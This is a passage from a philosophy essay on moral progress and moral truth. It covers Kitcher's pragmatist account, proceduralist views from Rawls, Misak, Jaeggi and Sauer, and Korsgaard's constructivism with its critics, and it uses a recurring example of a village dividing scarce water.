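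Kitcher explains in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012) that altruism varies in several ways, including how much weight a person gives to someone else's wishes, whose wishes she responds to, and in which situations. An altruism failure is a lack of responsiveness to others. It does not have to be a departure from some ideal, such as giving everyone's wishes equal weight, so Kitcher can describe the original problem without assuming that equality is right.

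Kitcher suggests that people began to remedy these failures at least fifty thousand years ago, when groups talked over the behaviour that kept causing trouble and agreed on rules against it. He points out that ethnographers have described similar discussions among hunter-gatherers. Since members of these groups depended on one another, he argues, they had to take everyone's wishes into account. He supports some parts of this history with evidence and offers others only as how things could have happened.

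Kitcher regards ethics as a social technology that people invented to solve a problem and can improve. Like other technologies, it has acquired further functions, because people who live together more successfully develop new wishes and new ideas of what a good life could be. Kitcher does not think the first people to make moral rules understood this. On his view, people have usually made moral progress blindly, and often only because excluded people protested too loudly to be ignored. He shares Dewey's hope that a better understanding of ethics would make progress more reliable.

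For Kitcher, a function depends on a problem, and a problem is more than a wish that someone cannot satisfy. The tensions of early human life frustrated the people who lived it, but the problem was partly objective because those tensions would have frustrated almost anyone in the same conditions, whatever that person wanted. One household's wish for a larger garden would not become a problem for ethics just because the household felt strongly about it.

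Allen Buchanan objected that Kitcher was describing two different functions, one of avoiding the social costs of altruism failures and another of remedying the failures even when this is not the best way to avoid the costs. Kitcher answers by comparing our limited altruism to a disease, and the frustration and conflict it causes to the pain. Because the disease causes so much trouble in so many areas of life, he argues, people have to treat the cause. This is an empirical claim, and it would be weakened if a group found an easy way to suppress the symptoms.

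Kitcher's theory also depends on his account of how ethics began. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists other possible origins for human norms. For example, people may have first needed rules to eat together without disgusting one another, or to avoid poisons and parasites. If so, remedying altruism failures was not the original function of ethics, and Kitcher would lose the basis for his accounts of progress and truth.

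Braddock and Rosenberg argue that norms must be much older than fifty thousand years and must have solved other problems first. Early humans used simple hand axes for about a million years before they made lasting improvements. Braddock and Rosenberg's explanation is that small groups kept losing good ideas because they had no norms for supporting the people who worked on tools and taught others to make them.

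Kitcher accepts that ethics may be older than he suggested, but replies that every such problem involved altruism failures, since people who keep failing one another cannot cooperate on anything for long. This answer is reasonable for hand axes, but it would not work as well for rules about poisons and parasites, because even people who cared deeply about one another would have needed to learn which plants to avoid.

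### Progress and truth

Unlike realists, who explain moral progress in terms of truth, Kitcher explains it as ethics performing its functions better. He then uses progress to explain truth.

The definition of truth applies to statements, but many moral rules are commands, such as "Tell the truth", which cannot be true or false. The rule's descriptive counterpart, the statement that telling the truth is good, can be true or false. A progressive transition is a change after which ethics performs its functions better. According to Kitcher, the descriptive counterpart of a rule is true if and only if people would adopt the rule in a progressive transition and would retain it through an indefinite sequence of further progressive transitions.

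Since the transition has to be progressive, a community cannot make a statement true by adopting the corresponding rule out of fear or fashion. The rule also has to last. If the village banned watering gardens during the drought, the ban might be progress, but the village would have no use for it once the rain returned. The definition concerns what people *would* adopt and retain, so a statement can be true before anyone has thought of the rule. In the same way, everyone can follow a rule whose corresponding statement is false, so Kitcher's account allows for shared error.

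Kitcher's definition refers to a rule surviving "an indefinite sequence" of progressive transitions, but in a passage from his book that Braddock and Rosenberg quote, he calls a change strongly progressive if what it introduces would survive in *any* such sequence. The stricter version is safer because it avoids contradictions. Suppose one series of improvements would lead the village to keep equal shares permanently, and another would lead it to keep a premium for seniority. If surviving one series were enough, it would be true both that shares should be equal and that they should not. Under the stricter version, neither statement would be true.

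Truth in this sense is more than minimal truth, because calling a moral statement true implies something about how well a rule would serve people over time. But it does not require moral facts, because it depends only on people's problems and on what would happen if they tried to solve them.

### Honesty as a moral truth

Kitcher's main example of a moral truth is that it is generally good to tell the truth and bad to lie. To establish that this is true by his definition, he has to show that introducing a rule of honesty was progress and that people would keep the rule through further progress.

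People need information from one another to get what they want. A hunter who asks where the herd has gone will usually do better with a true answer than a false one. Lying to him or refusing to answer therefore tends to frustrate his wishes, so lies are typically altruism failures. A group that adopted a rule of honesty would have fewer such failures, and adopting it would be progress.

In the second step, Kitcher assumes that people will go on living together, exchanging information, and needing it from others to reach their goals. As long as they do, lying will generally remain a failure to respond to others, and communities that gave up honesty would perform the original function of ethics less well. He also assumes that this function will continue to matter, because otherwise people might trade honesty for something else and still count the change as progress. On these assumptions, people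 would keep something like the rule through any further progressive transitions, and it is true that honesty is good.

Kitcher deliberately keeps the conclusion vague. He claims only that something like the rule would last, so later generations could add exceptions, perhaps for a lie that saves an innocent person from a murderer. A rule against all lying would be much less likely to survive, since a community could make progress by relaxing it. His account therefore seems to support general themes better than exact rules.

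### Moral truth in a changing environment

Braddock and Rosenberg object that a rule which solves a problem in one environment may not solve it in another. A white coat helps a polar bear in the Arctic, but would make it conspicuous if the ice melted. If moral truth depends on which rules keep solving people's problems, and their environment keeps changing, there may be no lasting rules and so no moral truths. People might even adopt one set of rules after another and eventually return to the first.

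They describe two extreme cases. In one, a new source of energy ends all scarcity, and altruism failures no longer do significant harm. Rules that remedied those failures would then have no function, yet most people would think the rules were still right. In the other, scarcity becomes so severe that two people cannot both survive on what they have. If they share equally, both die, although one could have lived.

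The village would face a version of the second case if its total supply fell to 48 units and each household needed at least 8 to survive. Equal shares would give each of the twelve households 4 units, and none would survive. If six households took 8 units each, they would live and the other six would die. Equal sharing might therefore be progress when the village has 120 units but a disaster when it has 48.

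Pragmatists about science can explain scientific truth as whatever inquirers would eventually agree on, and they can expect agreement because the laws of nature stay the same. Braddock and Rosenberg see no comparable reason to expect agreement on moral rules, since the conditions those rules must suit may keep changing. They add that traditional accounts of ethics avoid this difficulty because those accounts endorse roughly the same rules in any environment.

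Kitcher replies that his definition does not require a rule to suit every possible environment. He is concerned with what Dewey called the conditions of human life, which he takes to include living together and depending on others for information. People have a use for honesty as long as they live under these conditions. If they ever escaped them and became like self-sufficient angels, ethics would end, and there would be no further progressive transitions for honesty to survive. He admits that the single example of honesty does not settle the matter and that some familiar moral maxims may turn out not to be true.

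This reply works well for honesty, because even if energy and goods were plentiful, people would still need one another to tell the truth about where they had been or whether they were ill. It works less well for rules about sharing, because severe scarcity is compatible with everything Kitcher lists. People in the drought-stricken village would still live together and exchange information, but they could not save everyone by dividing the water equally. Kitcher could make the rule conditional, so that people should share equally when there is enough for all. But the more conditions a rule needs, the harder it is to know in advance that people would keep it.

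Kitcher's account of progress applies to one change at a time, so a community can improve its code without knowing which rules would last. The villagers could have good evidence that a revision was progress in their present drought without knowing whether its rule would survive all later improvements. To judge whether the rule states a moral truth, they would have to predict whether it would survive, which is much more uncertain.

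### What Dewey and Kitcher would ask about the water

Dewey would first ask how the village had described its problem. He would expect the villagers to revise that description as they learned more. He would also ask how each revision would affect people, and how everyone affected would value the results.

He would also want the village to experiment. It could adopt Revision B for a season and find out whether 8 units were enough for a junior household and whether the seniors missed the 3 they had given up. If the juniors had enough water but still resented their lower rank, that would be evidence for trying equal shares under Revision A. The villagers would still have to decide how much weight to give this resentment, but they would know more about both options.

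Revision C, which only teaches the juniors to accept their 5 units, might even pass a crude version of Dewey's test, since everyone might be content with the result. But it makes them content by discouraging the complaints that would have shown the code was failing. Dewey objected for much the same reason to teaching people to obey without question.

Under Revision D, Dewey would ask what happens to the people in the hamlet that loses its water. On Welchman's account, he thought that people who ignore others' interests often defeat themselves, because they make enemies and lose possible helpers. This gives the village a reason not to deprive the hamlet of water if the hamlet can retaliate or has something to offer. If the hamlet can neither retaliate nor offer anything, Dewey would have to rely on its claim to the water, and a village that shared no practices with the hamlet might refuse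 to recognise that claim.

Kitcher would locate the present code's altruism failure in the seniors, who keep water they do not need while the juniors go short. Revision B ends the shortage by moving 18 units from the seniors to the juniors, and Revision A by moving 30. Revision C relieves the symptoms without treating the altruism failure that causes them. But once the juniors had stopped wishing for more water, Kitcher would have to appeal to their needs to show that anything was still wrong.

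Kitcher's answer on Revision D depends on who counts. The first moral rules dealt with altruism failures inside small groups, and by that measure the village could take the hamlet's water and still make progress. Kitcher thinks people should now respond to a much wider range of others, because what they do affects lives far beyond their own group. He offers this as a proposal for everyone to discuss and does not claim that the history of ethics proves it, so a village could reject it without being mistaken about how ethics began.

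The original function of ethics may not be enough to choose between Revisions A and B. If the seniors' larger share serves some later function, such as rewarding long service, the village faces a functional conflict, and Kitcher would leave the choice to a conversation among the people it affects. He does allow for experts when people agree on a function and can serve it better without harming another function. An engineer who saved 18 units by mending a leak could bring every junior household up to 8 without taking water from the seniors or the hamlet. If there is no leak, somebody has to give up water, and no expert can decide for the village who that should be.

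## Judging a revision by how it was reached

When no expert can say which households should give up water, the villagers can still look for a fair way to decide. Proceduralists hold that a revision is correct because of the process that led to it. Dewey would test a new rule by how people fare under it, whereas a proceduralist asks how people arrived at the rule, including who took part and what they knew.

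### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure. A perfect procedure always gives the right result, and people can say what that result is without using the procedure. His example is dividing a cake equally by having the person who cuts it take the last slice. An imperfect procedure also has a right result that people can identify independently, but it doesn't always produce it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but a court that follows every rule may convict an innocent person. A pure procedure has no independent right result. If people gamble willingly at fair odds and nobody cheats, the winnings are fair however they turn out.

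*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* applies these distinctions to the revision of values. Suppose the villagers hold a meeting because they think this is usually a good way to find out what each household is due. They are using an imperfect procedure, and a realist could do the same. But if the new shares are right only because the villagers chose them at the meeting, the meeting is a pure procedure, and the only way to show that the shares were wrong would be to show that someone had broken its rules.

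Only the pure version competes with realism. Its main attraction is that people could tell whether they were making progress without first knowing morality's ultimate goals. The villagers would need to find out whether anyone had kept a junior household from speaking, which is easier than finding out what seniority is really worth.

### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) describes such a procedure, which he calls democratic contractualism. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* compares it to a well-run meeting with complaints as the agenda. Kellogg's (2022) review of the book, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists its eleven principles.

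The procedure starts when a person or group resents something that the accepted moral code permits. Their complaint alone does not prove that anything is wrong. Other people must endorse it as urgent, and Kitcher says they should be well informed, represent the community's different perspectives, and be disposed to sympathise with those who complain. If the community has more complaints than it can handle, it must not take up one while passing over another that everyone ranks as more urgent.

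People then propose responses, assess them and try them out. They may also conclude that the situation was not a problem after all. Otherwise, the inquiry ends when everyone the outcome might affect would accept the change from the old situation to the new one.

Kitcher places three conditions on the conversation: everyone it might affect must take part, they must all have the best available information, and they must regard one another with sympathy and as equals. Some of those affected, such as people not yet born, cannot attend, so others have to represent their perspectives. Kitcher means real people to use the method, and told Justice Everywhere that the French Citizens' Convention on Climate was a good start. He would like similar groups to meet around the world and then talk to each other. He does not expect people to call a meeting about every moral problem, but he thinks someone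 deliberating alone should try to follow the course the conversation would have taken.

In the village, the junior households resent having 5 units each, and well-informed neighbours would presumably agree that this is urgent. Kitcher's principles require the conversation to include everyone with a stake in either the present situation or the proposed one. The hamlet downstream has no stake in the present code, but it would lose 24 units under Revision D. Proposing D therefore brings the hamlet into the conversation, where it could refuse. Kitcher's earlier account was less strict, since it left the village free to count only its own members.

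Revision C would also fail, since informed participants would know that a household needs 8 units. If the juniors had already come to accept 5, no one would complain and the conversation would not start. Kitcher adds periodic reviews to guard against this. Revisions A and B remain possible.

### Actual and ideal conversations

No real meeting fully satisfies Kitcher's conditions. He therefore defines a justified resolution as one that an ideal conversation *would* endorse. On this definition, how a village reached its revision need not matter. Suppose the juniors won Revision B by refusing to work in the seniors' fields until the seniors gave in. B would still be justified if an ideal conversation would have endorsed it.

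This helps Kitcher with the objection from a commentator in his book that much moral progress has been "a history of power" rather than of conversation. Kellogg thinks both accounts leave out how opponents change their preferences, which are rooted in habits that talk alone seldom alters. His example is assisted dying. The American doctor Jack Kevorkian built a device that only the patient could activate, and a court convicted him of homicide in 1999. Kellogg thinks it took Kevorkian's prison sentence to open a debate that had been stuck on whether such deaths were suicide or homicide. Kitcher could accept this as an account of how people change their minds and still use the ideal conversation to judge the result.

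However, a pure procedure normally has to take place before it has a result. Nobody can say who would have won a lottery that was never drawn. If an ideal conversation about the water could end in either A or B, depending on who spoke first, there is no fact about which one it would endorse, and only an actual meeting can settle the matter. If the ideal conditions always led to B, an actual meeting would be an imperfect procedure for discovering that. So even if the ideal conversation is a pure procedure, actual meetings may only provide evidence of what it would endorse.

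Kitcher also separates justification from progress. He counts a change as progressive only if people would retain it through an indefinite series of further justified resolutions. Even people in an ideal conversation can therefore make a mistake, by endorsing a change that people in later conversations would drop. This definition is stricter than the one in *The Ethical Project*, which required lasting retention only for truth. Under the new definition, the villagers cannot be sure that Revision B is progress just because it ends the present shortage.

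### Withstanding all further argument

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, connected truth with inquiry in a similar way. Cheryl Misak extends his view to moral questions in *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000). On her account, a true moral belief is one that would withstand all further experience and argument. She does not predict that people will ever complete this inquiry or come to agree. Experience bears on moral beliefs because living under a rule, or hearing from someone who does, can give people reason to doubt it.

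Misak's "would withstand" and Kitcher's "would be retained" both allow a whole community to be wrong now, and neither gives anyone a way to confirm today that a belief or practice would last. But Kitcher's standard requires a change in practice to survive the problems people later take up, whereas Misak's requires a belief to survive any relevant experience or argument, including those that no complaint would ever prompt.

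Suppose the village adopts Revision B and keeps it indefinitely, and nobody ever objects to the seniors' 4 extra units. By Misak's standard, the belief that seniority earns a larger share would still be false if there were a good argument against it that nobody made. Her standard also leaves less room for different answers than Kitcher's. He accepts that traditions can progress along different paths, so one village might rightly keep B and another A. Misak's standard rules this out if the villages' beliefs contradict each other, because two contradictory beliefs could not both withstand every argument.

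A realist will say that Misak has the explanation backwards, and that a belief withstands all argument because it is true. They will add that a belief might survive every possible test and still be false. A follower of Peirce can ask what "false" would mean if no experience or argument could ever count against the belief. In practice, both sides would investigate a moral question in much the same way. Misak's account is hardly easier to apply than realism, because nobody can survey all future arguments.

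### Progress as learning

Other proceduralists look for learning rather than agreement. In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) imagines waking up able to fly. Even if she had always wanted to fly, it would be odd to say she had made progress at it, because she had not learned anything.

Like Kitcher, Jaeggi describes progress as movement away from a problem rather than towards a goal. The people who built the first punch-card machines, for example, were solving the problem in front of them, not aiming at the laptop, and their solutions gave rise to new problems. Jaeggi therefore thinks we understand what is good by understanding progress, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

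On her view, progress takes more than solving a problem. An agricultural society that runs out of food in a drought has a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still never builds storehouses, it also has a second-order problem, a failure in its ways of solving problems. Its institutions may obstruct the work, or its beliefs may prevent people from seeing the need for it. A society progresses when it overcomes second-order problems and so becomes better at learning. It regresses when something blocks or reverses its learning.

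The water shortage is the village's first-order problem. Its second-order problem may be that it has no way to adjust the shares when supplies fall, or that the juniors have no say in the code. If the village adopted Revision B for this drought and changed nothing else, it would probably have the same quarrel in the next drought. By Jaeggi's standard, it would do better to set up a council of all twelve households to review the shares every season. Her standard does not favour Revision A over B, but it counts Revision C as regressive because C would stop the village from learning from the juniors' thirst.

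In *Political Progress*, Zurn (2020) defends accounts of this type. He points out that if crime falls because people have moved away, that is a change for the better but not progress. He also argues that learning can be objective without a fixed moral standard. A new scientific theory improves on an old one if it solves the old theory's problems, solves others too, and explains why the old theory could not solve them. We can make this comparison without checking either theory against an independent reality, and Zurn thinks we can compare social arrangements in a similar way.

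Zurn offers this as an answer to the philosopher Amy Allen. She argues that critics who draw their standards from their own society must either appeal to timeless moral standards or merely congratulate their society on its own values. Zurn replies that these critics can point to an actual process of learning. His answer depends on being able to recognise learning without already knowing which values are better.

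### Learning the wrong lesson

Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, argues that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral progress. At the Wannsee Conference in 1942, Nazi officials used what they had learned from experience to solve the problem of how to murder millions of people, which was plainly not moral progress.

To show that learning is unnecessary, Sauer cites the banning of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and the legal recognition of gay marriage. Thalidomide is a poor example. Doctors had to discover that the drug was causing the defects, and governments then tightened the rules for testing new medicines, which is close to what Jaeggi means by solving a second-order problem. Sauer's better example is a person who stops taking crystal meth only because someone has locked him up. He is better off, but not because he learned something.

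If a regional court ordered the village to adopt equal shares of water, and the villagers obeyed without understanding why, the juniors would have enough water. The village's code would be better than before, even though the village had learned little. A defender of Jaeggi could call this an improvement but not progress, as Zurn does with falling crime. This reply preserves her definition of progress, but it means that learning cannot be what separates correction from mere change.

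The Wannsee example calls for a different answer. Jaeggi's summary, published in the same journal issue as Sauer's article, contains the beginnings of one, though it is not a reply to him. She writes that making something dysfunctional work again is not enough, because regressive problem-solving might do that too. She also counts Europe's turn to fascism as regression. She could therefore say that the officials had improved a method while shutting out almost everything they might have learned from their victims. But she would then have to explain why the victims' experience should have counted, and the obvious explanation is moral.

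Fuerstein makes a similar criticism. Opponents of immigration often say they have learned from experience that it failed. He thinks they are mistaken, but he explains why by appealing to their moral and factual errors rather than to how they formed their views. Saying that learning expands people's understanding does not help, since people can also expand their picture of the world by adding falsehoods. Even an accurate picture may not settle the issue. A man could accept that traditional gender roles are not natural and still want to live in a society that keeps them.

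Fuerstein prefers a standard he finds in Dewey, under which a society improves when people become more satisfied with it after informed reflection, with everyone's concerns counting equally. This standard openly relies on liberal values and applies to outcomes, so it is not purely procedural. It also implies that some societies have progressed further than others in their treatment of women. Jaeggi is wary of such comparisons because colonial powers used them to justify conquest.

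Sauer thinks this worry is misplaced. He argues that adults read better than second graders, but this gives nobody a reason to invade a second-grade classroom. He adds that a standard of learning would also rank societies, because some have learned more than others. He seems right that a procedural standard still produces a ranking. The important question is whether people use the ranking as an excuse for force.

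### Equality among the conditions

Kitcher's procedure requires participants to regard one another as equals, which is itself a moral commitment. Changing that condition could change the result. If the village voted with one vote per household, the six seniors and six juniors might tie. If each senior household had two votes for its rank, the seniors would win by 12 to 6 and could keep their 15 units. Under Kitcher's rule that everyone must accept the outcome, any senior household could block a revision that reduced its water. Only sympathy for the juniors and a willingness to treat their claims as equal to its own would keep it from doing so.

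A senior household that believes in rank can object that the conversation assumes what the juniors have to prove. The objection is partly right, because Kitcher assumes something about who must accept the code. But this assumption does not settle what the code should contain. An equal say in the conversation does not guarantee equal shares of water, and people who regard one another as equals might still agree to reward long service, as in Revision B.

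He thinks people can learn the conditions by studying clear cases of moral progress and asking what the reformers' conversations had in common. He also expects people to keep improving the conditions. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* contrasts this method with that of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who derives similar conditions from what any ideal discussion presupposes. But an appeal to clear cases will not persuade someone who doubts that they were progress.

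Misak argues for including people without starting from equality. Anyone who believes something takes it to be true, which on her account means expecting it to stand up to experience and argument. A senior household that believes the present code is fair therefore has reason to find out how the juniors live under it. If it refuses to listen, it fails a standard it accepted by holding that belief.

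This is a good argument for hearing the juniors, but a weaker one for giving them an equal say. The seniors could measure the juniors' thirst, listen carefully to their complaints, and still make the decision themselves. Zurn's argument against populism has the same limit. He defines populism by its claim to speak for the only real people, and he calls it regressive because political learning needs contributions from many different groups. Those contributions may be useful information even to a ruler who does not think the groups have any right to decide.

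Whether the commitment to equality is a fault depends on what the procedure is for. Neighbours who already accept that they owe each other a justification can openly assume equality and use the procedure to work out what they should do. But the commitment is a fault if someone argues that the procedure alone makes revisions correct, because the participants' equality then needs a justification that the procedure has not supplied.

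### Why following the procedure matters

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* says that an account of moral progress should explain why people ought to make it and show that it matters in itself. Kitcher can partly meet the first demand, because once the juniors have complained, seniors who ignore them are departing from the procedure. But the paper argues that if nobody complains, a pure proceduralist has no basis for saying that people ought to act. It suggests that proceduralists might accept this, because people usually discover that something is morally wrong only when others tell them.

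The paper treats the second demand as more serious. Alphabetizing a bookshelf is an improvement, but hardly anyone would call it moral progress, because it matters so little compared with something like abolishing slavery. Someone who uses a procedure to reach an independent moral goal can explain this difference by the importance of the goal, but a pure proceduralist has to explain it by something in the procedure itself.

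One way to justify a procedure for revising values is to start from a need that people will always have and carry the justification forward as they apply the procedure to new problems. For Kitcher, the need came from our limited altruism. Buchanan distinguishes remedying altruism failures from avoiding their costs, and if the need was only to avoid the costs, morality is a means to an easier life. According to the paper, this probably doesn't fit how moral people think, since the abolitionist John Woolman far more plausibly saw selling human beings as simply wrong than as an altruism failure. If responding to others is instead good in itself, Kitcher has a moral standard that does not come from the conversation, and his procedure is no longer pure.

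Kitcher could reply that people improve their moral inquiry when they stop asking what matters in itself and ask what will always serve their interests. The paper answers that this is an improvement only if serving people's interests is already the aim of moral inquiry. A follower of Dewey could also reply that people often come to care about something they first took up as a means. The paper reads Kitcher as allowing that greater altruism became a good within moral practice, whatever first led people to pursue it. This explains how people came to value altruism for itself, though a critic can still ask whether they are right to.

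The paper ends by suggesting that morality might resemble money or marriage, which exist because people take part in a shared practice. Perhaps collective acceptance creates moral facts in a similar way, and the practice matters because people could not make sense of their lives without it. These facts would depend on what people do, so they would not be moral facts in the realist's sense. The comparison may explain why morality matters to those who share the practice. But like Dewey's appeal to shared practices, it would not give the village a reason to listen to a hamlet outside the practice.

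## Korsgaard on correct principles as solutions to practical problems

Christine Korsgaard tries to derive morality from the need to decide what to do, which even people who share no customs have in common. If she succeeds, the village owes something to the hamlet downstream even if the two have never had any dealings. She agrees with Kitcher that moral principles solve problems, but the problem he describes began with the quarrels of early human groups, while hers faces anyone who can think about their own actions.

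### Concepts and conceptions

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, describes "right", "good", "obligation" and "reason" as "our names for the solutions to normative problems". A person has a normative problem when she is inclined to do something and can still ask whether she should. For example, a householder with a full bucket wants to keep everything in it, but wonders whether to give some to her neighbour. She can call whatever would answer her question "the right thing to do" before she knows what it is, just as someone with a leaking roof can talk about "the repair" before choosing between slate and tar.

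In *Realism and Constructivism in Twentieth Century Moral Philosophy*, Korsgaard (2008) says realists assume that the function of all concepts is to describe reality. She thinks a normative concept refers in outline to the solution of a practical problem, and that philosophers explain the concept by working out the solution.

Korsgaard uses Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. The concept of justice refers to the problem of how to share the benefits and burdens that people produce by cooperating. A conception of justice is a proposed solution. In Rawls's conception, everyone has the same basic liberties, and inequalities are acceptable only if they are attached to positions that everyone has a fair chance to fill and are to the greatest benefit of the worst off. For Korsgaard, a conception is correct if it solves the problem, so nobody has to compare it with a moral fact.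 This also explains how two villages with different codes can disagree about fairness, because they propose different solutions to the same problem.

In his later work, Rawls himself claimed less for his theory, calling it a practical doctrine that is neutral on deeper philosophical questions, so a realist could accept his principles too.

In the village, the concept of a fair share names the problem of dividing the water, and the four revisions are rival conceptions. Revision C leaves the juniors short, so it does not solve the problem. Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, but if the village applied his second principle to its water, it would choose Revision A, which gives the worst-off households 10 units instead of 8 under B. The seniors could justify a larger share only if it left the juniors with more than 10, perhaps by encouraging the seniors to dig a new well.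 The verdict on Revision D depends on whether the hamlet belongs to the group whose problem this is, which the concept does not settle.

### Korsgaard's case against realism

Korsgaard asks her readers to imagine that morality requires them to die rather than do a certain thing. Someone in this position may want to know whether such an extreme requirement is justified. A realist can answer that it is true that she must die, or repeat the reasons why morality requires it. Repeating the reasons would help only if she doubted that morality required it, but she already accepts that it does and is asking why she should do what morality requires.

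The British philosopher H. A. Prichard thought it was a mistake to ask why we should be moral. Answering that it is our duty assumes what we were asked to show, and answering that it will make us happy gives the wrong kind of reason. Korsgaard replies that Prichard confused two questions: whether a moral word applies to an action, and whether the requirement has any authority over us. He thought that answering the first also settled the second.

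Korsgaard also objects that realists treat ethics as applied knowledge, as if a good person used moral facts the way an engineer uses physics. In a passage quoted in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (Samuel 2022), she says that if the goodness of an action is just a fact, it seems to be an open question whether a person should apply it when deciding what to do. Suppose a senior household learns that each junior household is due 8 units of water. It still has to decide whether to act on this fact by giving up some of its own water. Adding the fact that people ought to act on moral facts would not help, because the household would have to decide whether to apply that fact as well.

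Korsgaard thinks we already understand one kind of requirement, the requirement to take the means to our ends. If a farmer decides to irrigate her field, she has a reason to fetch water, and few philosophers think a special kind of fact is needed to explain why. Korsgaard follows Kant in explaining this by what it is to will an end. Someone who wills an end, rather than merely wishing for it, sets herself to bring it about, and that includes taking the available means. Korsgaard hopes to explain moral requirements in the same way, by what is involved in willing anything at all.

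Korsgaard's last complaint is that realism does not help people who have begun to doubt morality. Realists believe in moral facts because they are already confident that they have obligations, so they cannot use those facts to restore the confidence of someone who has lost it.

A realist can accept this last point and reply that a theory may be true without reassuring anyone. The realist T. M. Scanlon, whom Samuel cites, also denies that the authority of reasons needs explaining. On his view, to say that a reason has a grip on someone is just to say that it is a reason for her. This is a good answer for a senior household that already sees its neighbour's thirst as a reason to share, because that household needs no second reason to care about the first, but it offers nothing to a household that denies that the thirst is a reason. Korsgaard's theory has to do better there.

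### From reasons to the value of humanity

Korsgaard starts from the claim that people, unlike other animals, can question their desires. An animal that wants water drinks it, but a person can notice that she wants to keep her water and ask whether to act on that desire. She can't answer by checking how strong the desire is. She needs a reason, by which Korsgaard means a consideration she can still endorse after reflecting on it.

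To treat a desire as a reason, a person needs a principle that tells her which desires to act on. Kant held that a free will cannot take its principle from outside, because it would then not be free. Nothing determines in advance what the principle must be, except that it must be a law. Kant's categorical imperative therefore requires people to act only on maxims they could will as laws. A maxim combines an action with its purpose, and Korsgaard uses an example from Plato to show that whether a maxim is good depends on how the two fit together. It is wrong to refuse to return someone's weapon because you want it for yourself, but right to refuse because the owner has gone mad. It is also fine to keep your own weapon because you want it. The bad maxim shares its action with one of the good maxims and its purpose with the other, so neither alone makes it bad.

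Korsgaard admits that this argument does not yet establish morality, because it leaves open whom the law has to cover. A person could make it her law to act on whatever she wants at the moment, or on what serves her interests over her whole life. A senior household could likewise adopt the law that senior households take 15 units, and follow it consistently. Korsgaard calls a law the moral law only if it covers every rational being. Under the moral law, people act only on maxims that all rational beings could agree to act on together.

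The law a person adopts depends on how she thinks of herself. A practical identity, in Korsgaard's terms, is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. She may value herself as a mother, a doctor or a member of a religion, and each identity gives her reasons. Her obligations come from what her identities forbid, which is why people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that." The head of a senior household may value himself for his rank and think that giving up water would betray it.

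He could stop caring about his rank, as people sometimes leave a profession or a church. But he could not give up every practical identity, because he would then have no reasons and could not act. His need for some identity comes from being a reflective creature who needs reasons, which is what Korsgaard means by his humanity, rather than from being a senior. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she concludes that since people cannot act without reasons, and their humanity is the source of their reasons, they must value their own humanity to act at all.

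The senior must then value the juniors' humanity as well. Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, meaning that one person's reasons can also be reasons for others. If the senior thinks his humanity gives the juniors a reason not to ignore his needs, he has to accept that theirs gives him the same kind of reason. She concedes that if reasons were essentially private, consistency would not force him to take the juniors' reasons into account.

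Many critics reject an earlier step, the inference that a person must value humanity because it is the source of her reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their objection that a condition of something's value need not itself be valuable. For example, thirst is part of what makes water valuable to the villagers, but none of them values being thirsty.

Korsgaard later argues in *Valuing Our Humanity* that when we take the things that are good for us to be worthy of rational pursuit, we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves. On this version, we don't have to infer our own value from the value of our ends. This is a better argument than the one from conditions, because people make choices and thirst does not. But it shows at most that a senior household treats itself as mattering. The household might explain this by its rank, so Korsgaard still needs to show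 that what it values in itself is something the juniors share.

### FitzPatrick on binding force

Even if Korsgaard is right that moral principles solve a problem every agent has, we can ask whether this is enough to make them binding. *The practical turn in ethical theory* (FitzPatrick 2005) examines her derivation of Kant's formula of humanity, which says that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard thinks this principle is binding only if she can derive it in a purely constructivist way. FitzPatrick raises problems for her constructivism and develops a realist answer to her question about the authority of moral principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is one of several critics who argue that her derivation tacitly relies on a realist premise about the value of humanity.

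The village shows why a critic might suspect this. An agent's problem, as Korsgaard first describes it, is to find a reason to act, and a senior who acts to protect his rank seems to have found one. Korsgaard could reply that he has not solved the problem because a solution has to respect everyone's humanity. But this adds a condition to the original problem, and she would need to explain why a solution has to meet it. If she says it is because humanity is valuable, she has assumed what she set out to derive.

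Korsgaard's best reply is that she adds no condition. When the senior decides that his rank is worth protecting, he relies on his own ability to judge what is worth doing. He therefore already treats that ability as having authority, and the juniors have the same ability. A realist would say that the ability really has value, and that its value explains why the juniors' thirst matters. If the senior asked why he should share, the realist could describe what it is like to live on 5 units and explain why the people who do so matter. That is more than insisting that he must share, so Korsgaard is too quick to say that realists can only insist.

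Still, unlike this realist, Korsgaard tries to show that what the senior already does commits him to valuing the juniors, whatever he thinks of their thirst. If her argument fails, neither she nor the realist can offer him a reason that he is bound to accept.

### Is Korsgaard's view a rival to realism?

Hussain and Shah (2012), in *Metaethics and Its Discontents*, make a different objection, arguing that Korsgaard's main claims, even if true, do not conflict with realism or with expressivism, the non-cognitivist view that moral judgments express attitudes. They distinguish what makes something good from what goodness is. Brushing your teeth may be good because it reduces plaque, but nobody thinks goodness is the property of reducing plaque. Similarly, someone might believe that we ought to follow a rule because God commands it, without believing that "we ought to follow it" just means that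 God commands it.

Hussain and Shah conclude that Korsgaard has told us something about which principles to accept and why, but has left open what we are doing when we call them correct. Suppose three villagers agree that Revision B is right because it solves the problem of sharing the water. The first thinks that solving the problem gives B a further property, rightness, which nobody can explain in other terms. The second thinks that calling B right expresses his acceptance of a norm requiring the village to adopt it. The third has never thought about what rightness is. All three can accept that correct principles are solutions to practical problems.

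They support this with an expressivist reading of one of Korsgaard's own arguments. She holds that someone who wills an end commits herself to taking the means. They read this commitment as accepting a norm that requires her to bring the end about. A person can accept a norm and fail to act on it, so their reading allows for someone who wills an end and irrationally neglects the means, as Korsgaard thinks an account should.

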